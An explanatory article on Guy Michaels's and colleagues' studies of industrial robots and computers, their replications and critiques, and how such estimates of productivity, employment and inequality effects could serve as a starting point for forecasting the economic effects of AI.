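# Guy Michaels's studies of robots and computers as a guide to forecasting AI's economic effects

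## What Michaels studied and how the robot study works

Industrial robots and computers have been in use long enough for economists to measure their effects on productivity, jobs and the demand for skills. The effects of artificial intelligence over decades can't be measured yet, and even its effects so far are hard to interpret. A November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review, *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, rests on the view that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. A forecaster can instead start with an earlier technology and ask how AI differs from it. One possible starting point is the study of industrial robots by Guy Michaels, a labour economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), and Georg Graetz of Uppsala University.

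Forecasters call a starting estimate of this kind a prior. It is what one would guess before looking at any evidence on the new case. A builder estimating how long a house will take, for example, might start from the last ten houses, then allow for a steep site. The more uncertain the prior, the more new evidence should change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior for a technology is an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, give or take 0.2, and that early data on the technology point to 1.0, give or take 0.4. If both errors follow a bell curve, the standard rule weights each figure by one over its squared margin of error. The prior then gets a weight of 25 and the data 6.25, for a revised estimate of 0.52. If the prior's margin were also 0.4, the two figures would count equally and the estimate would be 0.7. A forecaster who bases a prior for AI on robots therefore needs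 to know how reliable the robot figure is and how closely AI resembles robots.

### Michaels's work on automation

Michaels studied mathematics at Tel Aviv University and received a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006. He is an associate professor at LSE and, according to RFBerlin's profile *Guy Michaels*, directs a programme on neighbourhoods at LSE's Centre for Economic Performance. Much of his work is unrelated to machines. RePEc's bibliographic record *Guy Michaels* includes papers on flooded cities, oil windfalls in Brazil and planned neighbourhoods in Tanzania.

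Five papers deal with automation. In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (2014), Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen used data from eleven countries over 25 years to test whether information and communication technology (ICT: computers, software and communications equipment) had shifted demand away from middle-skilled workers. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Graetz and Michaels studied 71 recessions to see whether technology explains weak hiring afterwards. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they estimated the effect of industrial robots on productivity, prices and employment. Michaels, Ferdinand Rauch and Stephen Redding traced how the tasks of workers in US cities changed between 1880 and 2000 in a 2019 paper. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (2023), Edin, Evans, Graetz, Michaels and colleagues followed Swedish workers whose occupations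 shrank after 1985.

*Robots at Work* estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, which is value added per hour worked. This is the figure a growth forecaster can most readily use, but the conclusions it supports depend on how Graetz and Michaels arrived at it.

### The robots and the data

Graetz and Michaels took their robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The federation follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a machine arm or similar device that is automatically controlled, can be reprogrammed, serves several purposes and moves in three or more axes. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes a machine that can only fill bottles, because it has a single purpose, and software, because it has no moving parts. The machines that qualify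 are mostly factory equipment. They typically assemble, weld, dispense, handle and process, according to a summary Graetz and Michaels wrote for general readers, and some work outside factories, harvesting crops or inspecting power plants.

The data cover 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Most of the industries are in manufacturing, but they also include agriculture and utilities. The countries include the United States, South Korea, Australia and much of Europe. Each industry in each country is one observation, such as German transport equipment or Italian metals, for a total of 238. Hours worked, output and other economic figures come from EU KLEMS, a database that breaks national accounts down by industry. According to Graetz and Michaels, nobody had previously studied systematically and empirically what robots were already doing to the economy.

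Their central measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots per million hours worked by people. Average density rose by roughly 150% over the period, from 0.58 to 1.48. If a full-time worker puts in about 1,700 hours a year, that is a rise from about one robot per thousand full-time workers to two and a half. Robots were still rare in 2007, and they were very unevenly spread. Density grew fastest in Germany, Denmark and Italy, and among makers of transport equipment, chemicals and metals.

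Falling prices help to explain the spread of robots. Adjusted for quality, the price of a robot fell by almost 80% between 1990 and 2005. Every industry could buy the cheaper robots, but they were far more useful to a car plant full of welders than to a business with little for a robot arm to do. Graetz and Michaels use this difference between industries in the design of their study.

### From robot counts to an estimate

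The basic comparison is simple. Did the pairs that added more robots per hour between 1993 and 2007 also see productivity grow faster? In simplified form, the regression is:

change in outcome = a + b × robot increase + controls + error

The outcome can be labour productivity, wages, output prices, hours worked or total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The number of interest is b. Because the regression uses changes, anything permanent about a pair drops out, such as a long-standing German strength in cars. Other changes between 1993 and 2007 remain, so Graetz and Michaels add many controls and try alternative measures of robot use. The comparison also cannot detect any effect that robots had on all industries alike, because a common effect ends up in the constant, a.

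In the main estimates, the "robot increase" is the percentile rank of a pair's change in density, meaning its position when all the pairs are ordered from the smallest increase to the largest. The study uses ranks instead of the raw changes because most pairs added few robots and a handful added a great many. If five industries had density increases of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 1 and 15, a straight-line regression on those figures would have a slope determined almost entirely by the last industry, and the differences among the other four would barely affect it. With ranks of 1 to 5, every step counts the same.

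Using ranks solves a real problem, but it limits how the result can be applied. With ranks, b describes the gap in growth between low-ranked and high-ranked pairs, not the effect of one more robot. A move from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as a move from the 85th to the 95th, although the latter takes far more machines. Ranks are also purely relative. If every pair had added twice as many robots, all the ranks would have stayed the same. An equation like this therefore can't be used to predict a growth rate from a quantity of AI.

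### The two instruments

Robots and productivity could also be linked because industries with rising productivity have money to invest in robots. To deal with this, Graetz and Michaels use two instrumental variables, which are factors that shift robot use but should affect the outcome only through robot use. Both rely on the idea that robots are better at some tasks than at others.

One is an index of replaceability. Graetz and Michaels matched the tasks that industrial robots now perform with US occupations in which people did similar things in 1980, before robots were in wide use. They then calculated the share of each industry's 1980 hours worked in those occupations. An industry that had many welders and assemblers in 1980 gets a high score, whatever happened to it later.

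The other instrument measures how prevalent two physical tasks, reaching for objects and handling them, were in an industry's work. Robot arms do these tasks well, so industries whose workers did more of them had more to gain from robots when the price fell.

Estimation takes two steps. The first regression predicts each industry's robot increase from its replaceability score, and the main regression relates this predicted increase, instead of the actual one, to productivity. The predicted increase is free of one kind of reverse causation, because a boom in Danish metalworking after 1993, for example, cannot have changed how many welders American metal firms employed in 1980. Replaceability strongly predicted robot use. Graetz and Michaels also checked earlier years and found no significant relationship between replaceability and productivity growth before robots arrived. If high-scoring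 industries had already been growing more productive faster than others, the index would have been capturing something that predated robots.

Both instruments still call for caution. An industry with a lot of welding and handling in 1980 may also have been open to other changes after 1993, such as better conventional machine tools or the transfer of assembly work to low-wage countries. If those changes raised productivity, the two-step method would count the gain as an effect of robots. The check on earlier years cannot rule this out, because the other changes could have come at the same time as the robots. The scores also differ only between industries, so the 238 pairs have just 14 values of each score, and the scores cannot explain why one country's metal industry adopted robots faster than another's.

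A later critique, *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry-level Data*, finds a more technical fault, which is that one of the instruments is non-monotonic. An instrument should shift robot use in the same direction across its whole range. If a higher score goes with more robots in one part of the range and fewer in another, the two-step estimate combines comparisons that work in opposite directions, and its size no longer has a clear meaning. The instruments are probably most useful for checking the direction of the effect. To estimate its size, a forecaster has to rely on the plain comparison between pairs, where reverse causation remains possible.

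### What Michaels has said about later technology

Most of what Michaels has written about the future concerns robots. In *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015), Graetz and Michaels expected the benefits to continue as robots acquired new capabilities and as service robots, which work outside industrial production, matured. They pointed to preliminary figures showing that the number of robots and the range of their tasks were still growing after 2007. They also found some evidence of diminishing returns, with each further robot adding less than the one before, and concluded that robots were "not a panacea for growth". The conclusion of their 2018 paper again discusses further gains from service robots and diminishing returns, and includes a warning about drivers' jobs.

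In the introduction to their study of declining occupations, Edin and colleagues mention AI software as a challenge to lawyers, financial investors and even fashion designers. The average losses they measured were moderate, but they give three reasons in their conclusion why future decline could do serious harm. First, the declines in their data were gradual, and rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster, perhaps while job prospects worsen generally. Second, the most skilled occupations largely escaped decline, but new technologies may affect professionals who have invested heavily in skills that are of little use elsewhere. Third, low earners already lost a good deal, even in Sweden, where public institutions try to cushion such losses and help people change occupation.

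These warnings about direction are reasoned, but they come without estimates of how fast AI might replace an occupation or how much larger the losses would be. They also predate most of what people now mean by AI. An earlier VoxEU column summarising the 2019 working paper, *The individual consequences of occupational decline*, already contained the warning about machine learning in almost the same words. The draft of the full paper with the passage on lawyers and investors is dated 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the team wrote for general readers again, in Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), *What happens to people when machines replace them in the workplace?*, they repeated the point about machine learning and did not discuss chatbots or language models.

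That post, from October 2023, appears to be Michaels's latest public statement that touches on AI. His publication page at LSE, *Guy Michaels*, listed no paper on modern AI in September 2026. His recent research on technology, with Amanda Dahlstrand and Nestor Le Nestour, compares online with in-person medical consultations. Michaels has not published a forecast of AI's effects on growth, employment or inequality, so any such figure attributed to him is someone else's extrapolation from his results on robots and computers.

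## Turning the robot estimate into a productivity forecast

Graetz and Michaels turned their regression into a growth rate by asking how productive the 17 economies would have been in 2007 if every industry had kept its 1993 robot density. The calculation uses three numbers: the effect of robots in the industries that use them, those industries' share of the economy, and the number of years over which the effect built up. Anyone applying the result to AI has to choose a replacement for each number.

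### From a coefficient to 0.36 points a year

The effect comes from b, the coefficient on the increase in robots. In the baseline regression b is about 0.64, but for this calculation Graetz and Michaels chose 0.35, from a stricter regression that allows each industry its own trend. They describe the result as conservative.

The regression uses each pair's rank by robot increase, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and the logarithm of productivity. A coefficient of 0.35 means that moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top adds 0.35 to log productivity over the 14 years, so a pair halfway up gains 0.175. Subtracting 0.175 from log productivity lowers productivity by 16%, about the loss that Graetz and Michaels calculate for the robot-using industries as a group.

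Those industries made up 32% of the economy, so the loss for the whole economy is 0.32 × 16%, or 5.1%. Spread over 14 years, that comes to 0.36 percentage points a year, or about 18% of labour productivity growth, which averaged 2% a year in the period. The published figure is a cautious choice from a wide range, since the same rough arithmetic with the baseline coefficient of 0.64 would give a loss of 27% in the robot-using industries and a contribution of about 0.6 points a year.

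Some accounts give 0.37 instead of 0.36. In Graetz and Michaels's March 2015 version, 0.37 is the contribution to GDP growth and 0.36 the contribution to labour productivity growth. But for labour productivity, the abstract of the manuscript accepted in 2018 gives 0.37, and the abstract of the published article gives 0.36. The difference is far too small to affect a forecast, and rounding could account for it, since dividing 5.1% by 14 gives 0.364 and compounding gives 0.374.

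### Steam, computers and roads

Graetz and Michaels compare robots with earlier technologies. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.35 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1850 and 1910. Robots' annual contribution was almost the same, but steam's lasted about four times as long, so its total contribution was about four times as large. Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer estimated that ICT added 0.6 points a year in the European Union and 1.0 in the United States between 1995 and 2005. John Fernald estimated that road building added about 1 point a year in the United States between 1953 and 1973.

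Robots' contribution is impressive by comparison because there were so few of them. The services of ICT capital were worth at least five times those of robots, yet ICT's contribution was only two to three times as large. Robots may have been an exceptionally good investment, or the regression may attribute to them gains that had other causes. The ICT figures come from growth accounting, which calculates a technology's contribution largely from how much firms spend on it. That method can hardly produce a large estimate for a small stock of machines, but a regression can.

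Instead of relying on robots alone, a forecaster could use all four technologies, which gives a range of roughly 0.35 to 1 percentage point a year. That range is probably too high for new technologies in general, because economists measured steam, computers and highways for their importance and don't estimate the growth contribution of inventions that failed.

### Rerunning the study on industries that use robots

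Karim Bekhtiar, Benjamin Bittschi and Richard Sellner, economists in Vienna, reran the study using code that Graetz and Michaels had shared. Their critique, which found the fault in one of the instruments, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024. Their most detailed results are in a working paper from December 2021.

Their main objection concerns industries with hardly any robots. Robot density rose by an average of 1.8 robots per million hours in manufacturing and mining, but by only 0.03 in the other industries (agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research). Ranking the pairs hides the size of this difference. In the first version of their paper, from February 2021, Bekhtiar and his co-authors reported that the middle pair had added 0.087 more robots per million hours than the pair at the 5th percentile, while the pair at the 95th percentile had added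 7.8 more than the middle one.

Both gaps span 45 percentiles, so the regression treats them as equal, and its coefficient of 0.35 implies a productivity gain of about 17% for each. A gain that large is at least conceivable for the upper gap, which amounts to one extra robot for every 75 or so full-time workers, but it is not believable for the lower gap, which amounts to one for every 6,800.

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner therefore kept only manufacturing and mining, and added controls for trade and the age of the workforce. Age matters because industries short of middle-aged workers, whom robots mostly replace, have more reason to buy robots, and an ageing workforce may itself affect productivity. The table shows b for labour productivity with all these controls. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

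| Method | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison between pairs | 0.66* | 0.33 |
| Allowing each industry its own trend | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Replaceability instrument | 1.21* | 0.61* |

Two of the three estimates fall by half. The full sample is suspect because allowing each industry its own trend halves the plain estimate in the first column, which suggests that much of it reflected lasting differences between industries rather than robots. Among robot-using industries, the same adjustment has a smaller effect and raises the estimate. The instrumented estimate for total factor productivity falls by only about a fifth, from 0.91 to 0.72.

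Bekhtiar and his co-authors estimate that economy-wide productivity in 2007 would have been 3.5% lower without the new robots, instead of 5.1%. That is 0.25 points a year. Their coefficient for this step, 0.374, is slightly above the 0.35 that Graetz and Michaels used, and corresponds to a loss of about 17% in robot-using industries. The economy-wide loss must therefore be smaller mainly because those industries make up roughly a fifth of the economy in the new calculation, instead of a third. With the Bekhtiar team's preferred estimate from the table, 0.61, the economy-wide loss is 4.4%, or about 0.3 points a year. The corresponding estimate for all industries, 1.21, would imply a loss of 13.5%, which they consider unreasonably high.

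Their own results have changed too. In the February 2021 version, which covered manufacturing without mining, the plain estimate dropped from 0.66 to 0.02, and they described the effects in the abstract as collapsing. It rose to 0.27 once they controlled for the age of the workforce. The estimate is fragile because it depends so much on a few control variables. It is also imprecise. The 0.61 in the table has a standard error of 0.29, so the data are compatible with anything from just above zero to about 1.2. A fair prior would be 0.3 points a year, give or take 0.2. That margin is a judgement, but it should be wide enough for good evidence about AI itself to outweigh the prior quickly.

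### Later studies and diminishing returns

Many economists have since estimated the effect of robots on productivity, so a forecaster should not base a prior on the first study alone. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider 2025) collects 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concludes that robots have so far provided "at best, a small boost". It also finds strong evidence of publication bias. Studies that find a positive effect are more likely to be published, so the average published estimate is too high. Schneider works for Goethe University Frankfurt and for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, so his affiliations give him no obvious reason to understate the effect of robots.

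Schneider's result is a reason to lower the prior, but it does not supply a number to replace 0.36. To make such different studies comparable, he converted their estimates into partial correlations, which measure how closely robots and productivity move together once other factors are held constant, not how many percentage points robots add.

It is unclear whether the effect has faded since 2007. In work that Schneider reviews, Almeida and Sequeira extended the original analysis to more countries and found much weaker effects from 2008 to 2017. Capello and colleagues found none across 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017. But Mahlberg and his co-authors (2023), who treated robots as a separate input to production, found that robots contributed to productivity growth in all 35 countries they studied and that the contribution became more important after 2009. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner's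 estimates for 2010 to 2015 were similar in size to the earlier ones but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The diminishing returns that Graetz and Michaels reported have better support, since Schneider finds the same tendency across the 85 studies. One explanation is that firms automate the easiest tasks first. Each further task is harder, and the machine that does it may be only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. Returns may not diminish from the first robot, however. In another study by Almeida and Sequeira, the link between robots and productivity was negative where firms used robots least, strongest at middling levels and absent at the highest. If AI follows a similar course, a forecaster can't multiply the effect of the first wave of adoption by the number of waves to come.

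### Effects outside the robot-using industries

The step from 16% to 5.1% assumes that robots did not raise productivity in the rest of the economy. The regression cannot confirm this convenient assumption because it cannot detect gains common to all industries.

Such effects could raise or lower the estimate. Cheaper vehicles and metal parts help builders and hauliers that own no robots, which would make 0.36 too low. But workers who leave a factory may end up in less productive service jobs, which would make it too high. Schneider reports that Capello and colleagues give this shift as the main reason they found no effect in European regions. A car industry that adds robots may also take orders from a rival abroad. If the rival's plants then run half empty, part of the measured gap is the rival's loss and not the adopter's gain, so adding up the gains of individual industries would overstate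 the effect on all the countries together.

For AI, the unmeasured effects could be larger than the measured ones, because a technology used in research, management and software affects what every other industry can buy.

### How economists have used the figure

The estimate reached policymakers quickly. According to Robohub's *White House economic report looks to robotics for the future*, the White House's 2016 *Economic Report of the President* cited it as showing that robots added 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth, about a tenth of the total, and 0.36 points to labour productivity growth. The same article includes the claim that robotics has played as large a role in the US economy as the steam engine. This overstates the finding, because the estimate is an average over 17 countries, not a figure for the United States, and robots matched steam only in their annual contribution to growth.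 Brookings' *Robots are infiltrating the growth statistics* also reported both numbers. Seamans's (2016) slides, *Robotics, Automation and the Economy*, used the 0.36 figure as evidence for a link between robots and growth but put a question mark on the link.

These authors cited the figure to show that robots mattered, without projecting it forward. Gilbert Cette and colleagues, as Schneider describes, used the estimate in growth accounts covering 1960 to 2019. They found that robots contributed to productivity growth but were not a main driver of it, and they saw no sign that robots would bring about a significant revival. An effect can be large in the industries concerned but add little to national productivity growth.

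### Scaling the estimate to AI

The simplest way to base an AI forecast on robots is to keep the effect within industries and change the share of the economy affected and the number of years adoption takes. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that AI lifts productivity by as much as robots did where they were used, so that an industry would be 16% less productive without it. Suppose it also reaches 80% of the economy instead of a third. The economy-wide effect is then 0.80 × 16%, or 12.8%. That is 0.9 percentage points a year if adoption takes 14 years, or 1.8 points if it takes seven.

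Faster adoption brings the productivity gain sooner but does not make it larger. In both cases, the final level of productivity would be 12.8% lower without AI, and the extra growth then stops unless the technology keeps improving. A forecast of "1.8 points a year" therefore needs an end date, or a reader may carry the rate forward for decades.

An industry counts as "reached" in this calculation only if its average gain is at least 16%, because that figure is an average over whole industries, including all the work in a car plant that no robot does. A law firm where a few people use a chatbot to edit letters does not qualify. Even if 80% of firms report using AI, the share that belongs in the formula may be far lower. In the replication, the economy-wide estimate for robots fell by about a third, largely because Bekhtiar and his co-authors stopped counting industries that had almost no robots.

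Raising the share of the economy affected from a third to 80% multiplies the forecast by 2.5, and shortening the period from 14 years to seven doubles it. If the true effect within industries is only half as large, as two of the three estimates in the replication suggest, every forecast is halved. The possible forecasts then run from about 0.2 points a year (an 8% gain in a third of the economy over 14 years) to 1.8. Most of that range depends on how far and how fast AI will spread, and a study of robots contains no information about either.

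The result is also a gain relative to a world without AI, so simply adding it to the recent growth rate would be a mistake. Suppose productivity has been growing by 1.5% a year, with robots contributing 0.3 percentage points. If their contribution disappears just as AI adds 0.9 points, growth rises to 2.1%, not 2.4%.

### Building a forecast from tasks

The main alternative is to estimate AI's effects directly instead of starting from an earlier technology. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect, weighted by economic value, by the average cost saving on those tasks. In a made-up example, if AI affects 5% of tasks by value and makes them 10% cheaper, the economy gains 0.5%. Schneider reports that Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.53% in total over ten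 years.

This figure measures total factor productivity, so it is not directly comparable with the robot estimate of 0.36 points a year, which measures labour productivity. When total factor productivity rises, firms also invest more, and the extra capital raises output per hour further. In a standard growth model in which capital earns a third of income, labour productivity eventually rises one and a half times as much as total factor productivity. Acemoglu's ceiling then becomes about 0.8% over the decade, or 0.08 points a year. That is less than a quarter of the robot estimate and less than a tenth of the 0.9 points in the illustration.

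The two procedures are more alike than this gap suggests, since each multiplies how much of the economy a technology affects by how much it helps there. Acemoglu counts only the tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, and he needs separate evidence on how many there are and how much AI saves on each. The robot method counts whole industries and estimates the gain from historical data. Its estimate therefore includes benefits that a list of tasks would miss, such as gains from reorganising a factory around its machines, but also any errors in the regression. With the task method, a forecaster can update each part separately, which is an advantage because AI systems can do far more now than in 2024. Someone who thinks Acemoglu's share of tasks is out of date can replace that number and keep the rest.

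Used this way, each method yields a one-off rise in the level of productivity, so neither can produce growth that keeps accelerating. Jakub Growiec, whose work Schneider summarises, models a fully automated economy in which growth depends on how fast programmable hardware accumulates, and in which the growth rate itself could go on rising if the hardware also keeps getting more efficient. In 2021 William Nordhaus examined the evidence for such an acceleration and concluded that it would come, if at all, only in the distant future. A forecaster who gives it a serious chance has to add it as a separate scenario with its own probability, since no plausible choice of reach and speed will produce it from the robot estimate.

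## Forecasting jobs and inequality from robots and computers

An industry whose productivity rises needs fewer hours of work for each unit of output, but it may sell more units, so a productivity forecast isn't enough to predict what will happen to jobs. Graetz and Michaels also found no statistically significant effect of robots on total hours worked.

### How much job loss the robot study can rule out

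Graetz and Michaels found no statistically significant effect of robots on hours worked, but this does not show that robots had no effect. The coefficients and standard errors in their 2015 draft imply wide confidence intervals. In the plain comparison, a country-industry pair halfway up the ranking by robot increase ended the 14 years with about 2% more hours than it would have had at the bottom, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% fewer to 12% more. With the replaceability instrument, the estimate is 12% fewer hours, with an interval from 25% fewer to 2% more. The study therefore found no mass job loss, but its less favourable estimate does not rule out that a typical robot-using industry lost a quarter of its hours.

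Further checks gave mixed results. Two alternative instruments, both based on how many robots industries already had in 1993, gave small positive effects. When Graetz and Michaels left out agriculture, the effect became negative and significant, although the plain estimate faded again once they allowed each industry its own trend. Including agriculture makes industries without robots appear to lose more work for reasons unrelated to robots, because farm hours fell by 28% on average while farms added almost no robots.

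Robot counts alone would have been a poor guide to where jobs were at risk. Hours worked rose slightly in transport equipment manufacturing, which added the most robots, but fell by more than half in textile manufacturing, which added few.

Between 1993 and 2007, output in industries with many new robots grew about as much as productivity, so hours barely changed in the plain comparison. Newer data are less reassuring. Almeida and Sequeira found that after 2008 robots raised productivity less, mostly by reducing hours.

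### When cheaper products create jobs

Graetz and Michaels use a simple model to explain why robots can either increase or reduce employment. One sector produces with robots and workers, and the other with workers alone. When robots get cheaper, firms in the first sector replace some workers with robots, which reduces hours. Their product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which increases hours. Employment in the robot-using sector rises only if customers respond more strongly to the cheaper product than firms respond to the cheaper robots by replacing workers.

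Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity rises by 16% and prices fall by 10%. The change in hours worked then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 5% and hours fall by 9%, while with an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 23% and hours rise by 6%. The break-even elasticity is about 1.4. It would be 1 if labour were the only cost and firms passed the whole saving on to customers, so the effect on jobs also depends on how hard firms compete on price.

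The elasticity is larger for a narrowly defined product. Few people will buy a car instead of a house because cars have become cheaper, but many will buy a German car instead of an American one if German cars have become cheaper. Forecasters can therefore reasonably assume a stronger response from buyers when forecasting for a single country than for the world.

The response is stronger still for a single firm. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023), in *Robots and Workers*, used Dutch data from 2009 to 2020 and found that firms that adopted robots increased their hours, while their competitors in the same industry did worse. In a later version of this work, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that adopters gained roughly 15% in output and 4% in employment compared with similar firms, much as in earlier studies of France and Spain. Adding up these gains would overstate job creation, because some of the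 jobs came from competitors. Firms with growing orders also tend to hire people and buy machines at the same time, so robots may not have caused all of the growth.

### Job losses in American local labour markets

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 commuting zones across the United States, which approximate local labour markets, instead of comparing industries or firms. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries before the recent advances in robotics with the later spread of robots in those industries. Detroit had the highest exposure. An American industry might automate because it is in trouble, so they used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to predict exposure in the United States.

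They found that between 1990 and 2007 one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that disappeared because local people had less to spend. The most exposed zones had followed similar trends to other zones from 1970 to 1990, and the car industry alone does not explain the result.

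The national effect should be smaller, because other areas benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment, or about 400,000 jobs, and 0.42% of wages. This estimate is less secure than the local ones, because it comes from a model in which they assume, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

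Acemoglu and Restrepo also show how to turn their result into a forecast. In an aggressive scenario from Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy, the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025, which would mean 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers. Multiplying that increase by the national estimates gives an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower and wage growth about 2 points lower over the decade. They can make this calculation because their measure counts robots instead of ranking industries. The calculation assumes that each additional robot reduces employment and wages by the same amount, and they warn that the response may change once robots are widespread.

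The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate is about half a percent of all jobs. Even if the whole loss had fallen on the robot-using third of the economy, hours there would have dropped by only about 1.5%, well inside both confidence ranges from Graetz and Michaels's draft. Their method could not have detected a loss that small, and it would have missed the jobs lost in shops.

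### Recessions and the American exception

Graetz and Michaels have also suggested that the United States may differ from other rich countries, and their work on recessions gives this idea some support. American employment used to grow by a little over 5% in the two years after a recession, but since the early 1990s it has grown by just under 1% over the same period. One theory is that firms cut routine jobs in a recession and then use technology instead of rehiring. If so, other countries that have adopted similar technology should have jobless recoveries too.

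Graetz and Michaels tested this on 71 recessions, using data on 28 industries in 17 countries from 1970 to 2011. GDP recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment recoveries did not slow significantly. They also did not worsen in industries with a lot of routine work or in those most exposed to robots, and middle-skilled workers did not fall further behind.

In the United States, by contrast, hours in routine-intensive industries recovered more slowly after 1985. For each standard deviation of routine intensity, growth in hours in the first year of recovery was about 2 percentage points lower, relative to the earlier pattern. Technology may be part of the reason, but Graetz and Michaels also mention weaker unions and longer unemployment benefits.

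The international result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate slowdown. Growth in hours worked in the first year of recovery was 0.3 percentage points lower after 1985, give or take 1.1. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a pattern in American data will appear in every country that uses the same machines.

### Which workers lost from robots

A small change in total hours can hide large changes for particular groups. The table shows the estimated effect on hours at each level of schooling. As before, the estimates are for a pair halfway up the ranking and are calculated from the 2015 draft. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

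| Workers | Plain comparison | Replaceability instrument |
|---|---|---|
| High-skilled | +9% | +2% |
| Middle-skilled | −3% | −12%* |
| Low-skilled | −6% | −19%* |

In the draft, Graetz and Michaels reported some evidence of losses for both low- and middle-skilled workers. In the 2018 article, they emphasize only that robots reduced the low-skilled share of employment. The older wording still circulates, for example in a Robohub summary where Graetz and Michaels wrote that robots "may be a threat to low- and middle-skilled workers".

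The two versions are compatible, because a group can lose hours without losing its share of them. Suppose an industry uses 30 hours of low-skilled work, 50 of middle-skilled and 20 of high-skilled, and robots reduce these to 24, 44 and 20. Middle-skilled workers have lost 12% of their hours but still work half of the total, while the low-skilled share has dropped from 30% to 27%. Forecasters should use the change in hours to estimate how many people will need other work, and the change in shares to estimate relative demand for different workers.

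Even the low-skilled result is uncertain. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner showed that, like the productivity estimate, it depends heavily on which industries are in the sample. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses at every level of schooling up to a college or professional degree, and no gains even for people with a master's or doctorate. The job losses were mostly in routine manual work, among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the distribution.

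Workers received little of the productivity gain as higher pay. In the 2015 draft, robots' effect on average wages is 8% of their effect on productivity, so a 10% productivity gain would go with a wage gain of about 0.8%. Some of that wage gain may not reflect raises, because the average also rises when low-paid workers leave. But the estimate could also be too low, because industries that hire from the same pool of workers have to keep their wages fairly close, and comparing industries misses any gain they share.

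Customers received some of the rest through lower prices. It is less clear how much went to the owners of firms. Graetz and Michaels estimated a fall in labour's share of income, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Acemoglu found that labour's share fell by about 5 percentage points among the Dutch adopters compared with similar firms.

### Computers and the middle of the labour market

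Computers affected a different group of workers. Michaels and colleagues compared industries in the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. In industries where ICT grew faster, demand shifted from middle-educated to highly educated workers, with little effect on the least educated. The usual explanation is that computers were good at routine tasks, such as those of a bank clerk, and made analytical work more productive, but were little help with cleaning a building or driving a taxi.

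This study measures demand for each group by its share of the total wage bill, which reflects both pay and hours. In the working-paper version, Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010) found that when ICT capital rose by 1 percentage point relative to an industry's value added, the middle group's share fell by 0.8 points and the graduates' share rose by about 0.5 points. They describe these results as correlations because they had no natural experiment. The results lost statistical significance when they allowed each industry its own trend, which they took as a sign that the same industries were changing in every country.

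ICT and research spending together explain up to a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates. Graduates' share of the wage bill rose from about 14% to 24%, so technology accounts for at most 2.5 of those ten percentage points. ICT alone explains 9% to 13% of the growth in estimates without instrumental variables, and 22% to 28% in estimates with them. Trade also seemed to matter, but not after Michaels and colleagues accounted for research spending.

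The middle group's share of the wage bill rose by almost 9 percentage points over the whole period, and fell only between 1998 and 2004. A likely reason is that many more people were finishing school, which can outweigh a fall in demand for each of them. A forecast of this share based only on the effect of ICT would have got the direction wrong. Forecasts of inequality therefore need assumptions about both education and technology.

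### What happens to people in shrinking occupations

Workers can retrain or change jobs, and studies of industries don't follow them when they do. Edin, Evans, Graetz, Hernnäs and Michaels followed individual workers in Sweden, comparing the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of people whose 1985 occupations later shrank with those of similar workers in other occupations. Official forecasts of employment by occupation helped them identify declines that people had not expected. They also had data on workers' cognitive and other skills, so they could check that the declining occupations had not simply attracted people who would have earned less anyway.

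On average, workers in declining occupations lost 2% to 5% of their total earnings over the 28 years, or about 6 to 18 months' pay. Those who started as the lowest earners in their occupation lost 8% to 11%, or two to three years' pay. Workers lost earnings because they were paid less when in work, worked for fewer years and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

Losses of this kind would barely change national averages. If a tenth of all workers were in declining occupations, average earnings across the workforce would be only 0.2% to 0.5% lower, even though some people had lost several years' pay. A forecaster who expects a modest effect on average earnings should still estimate the losses of the people most affected. The Swedish figures probably understate the losses in countries that give displaced workers less help.

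### Predicting losers from tasks

Robots did the most harm to the least educated workers, while computers did the most harm to those with a middle level of education. A forecaster who expected robots to harm the same group as computers would have been wrong. In both cases, the workers who lost out were those whose tasks the technology could do cheaply. Their education mattered because it was linked to the kind of work they did. It is therefore safer to predict who will lose out from the tasks a technology does than to assume it will always harm the same skill group.

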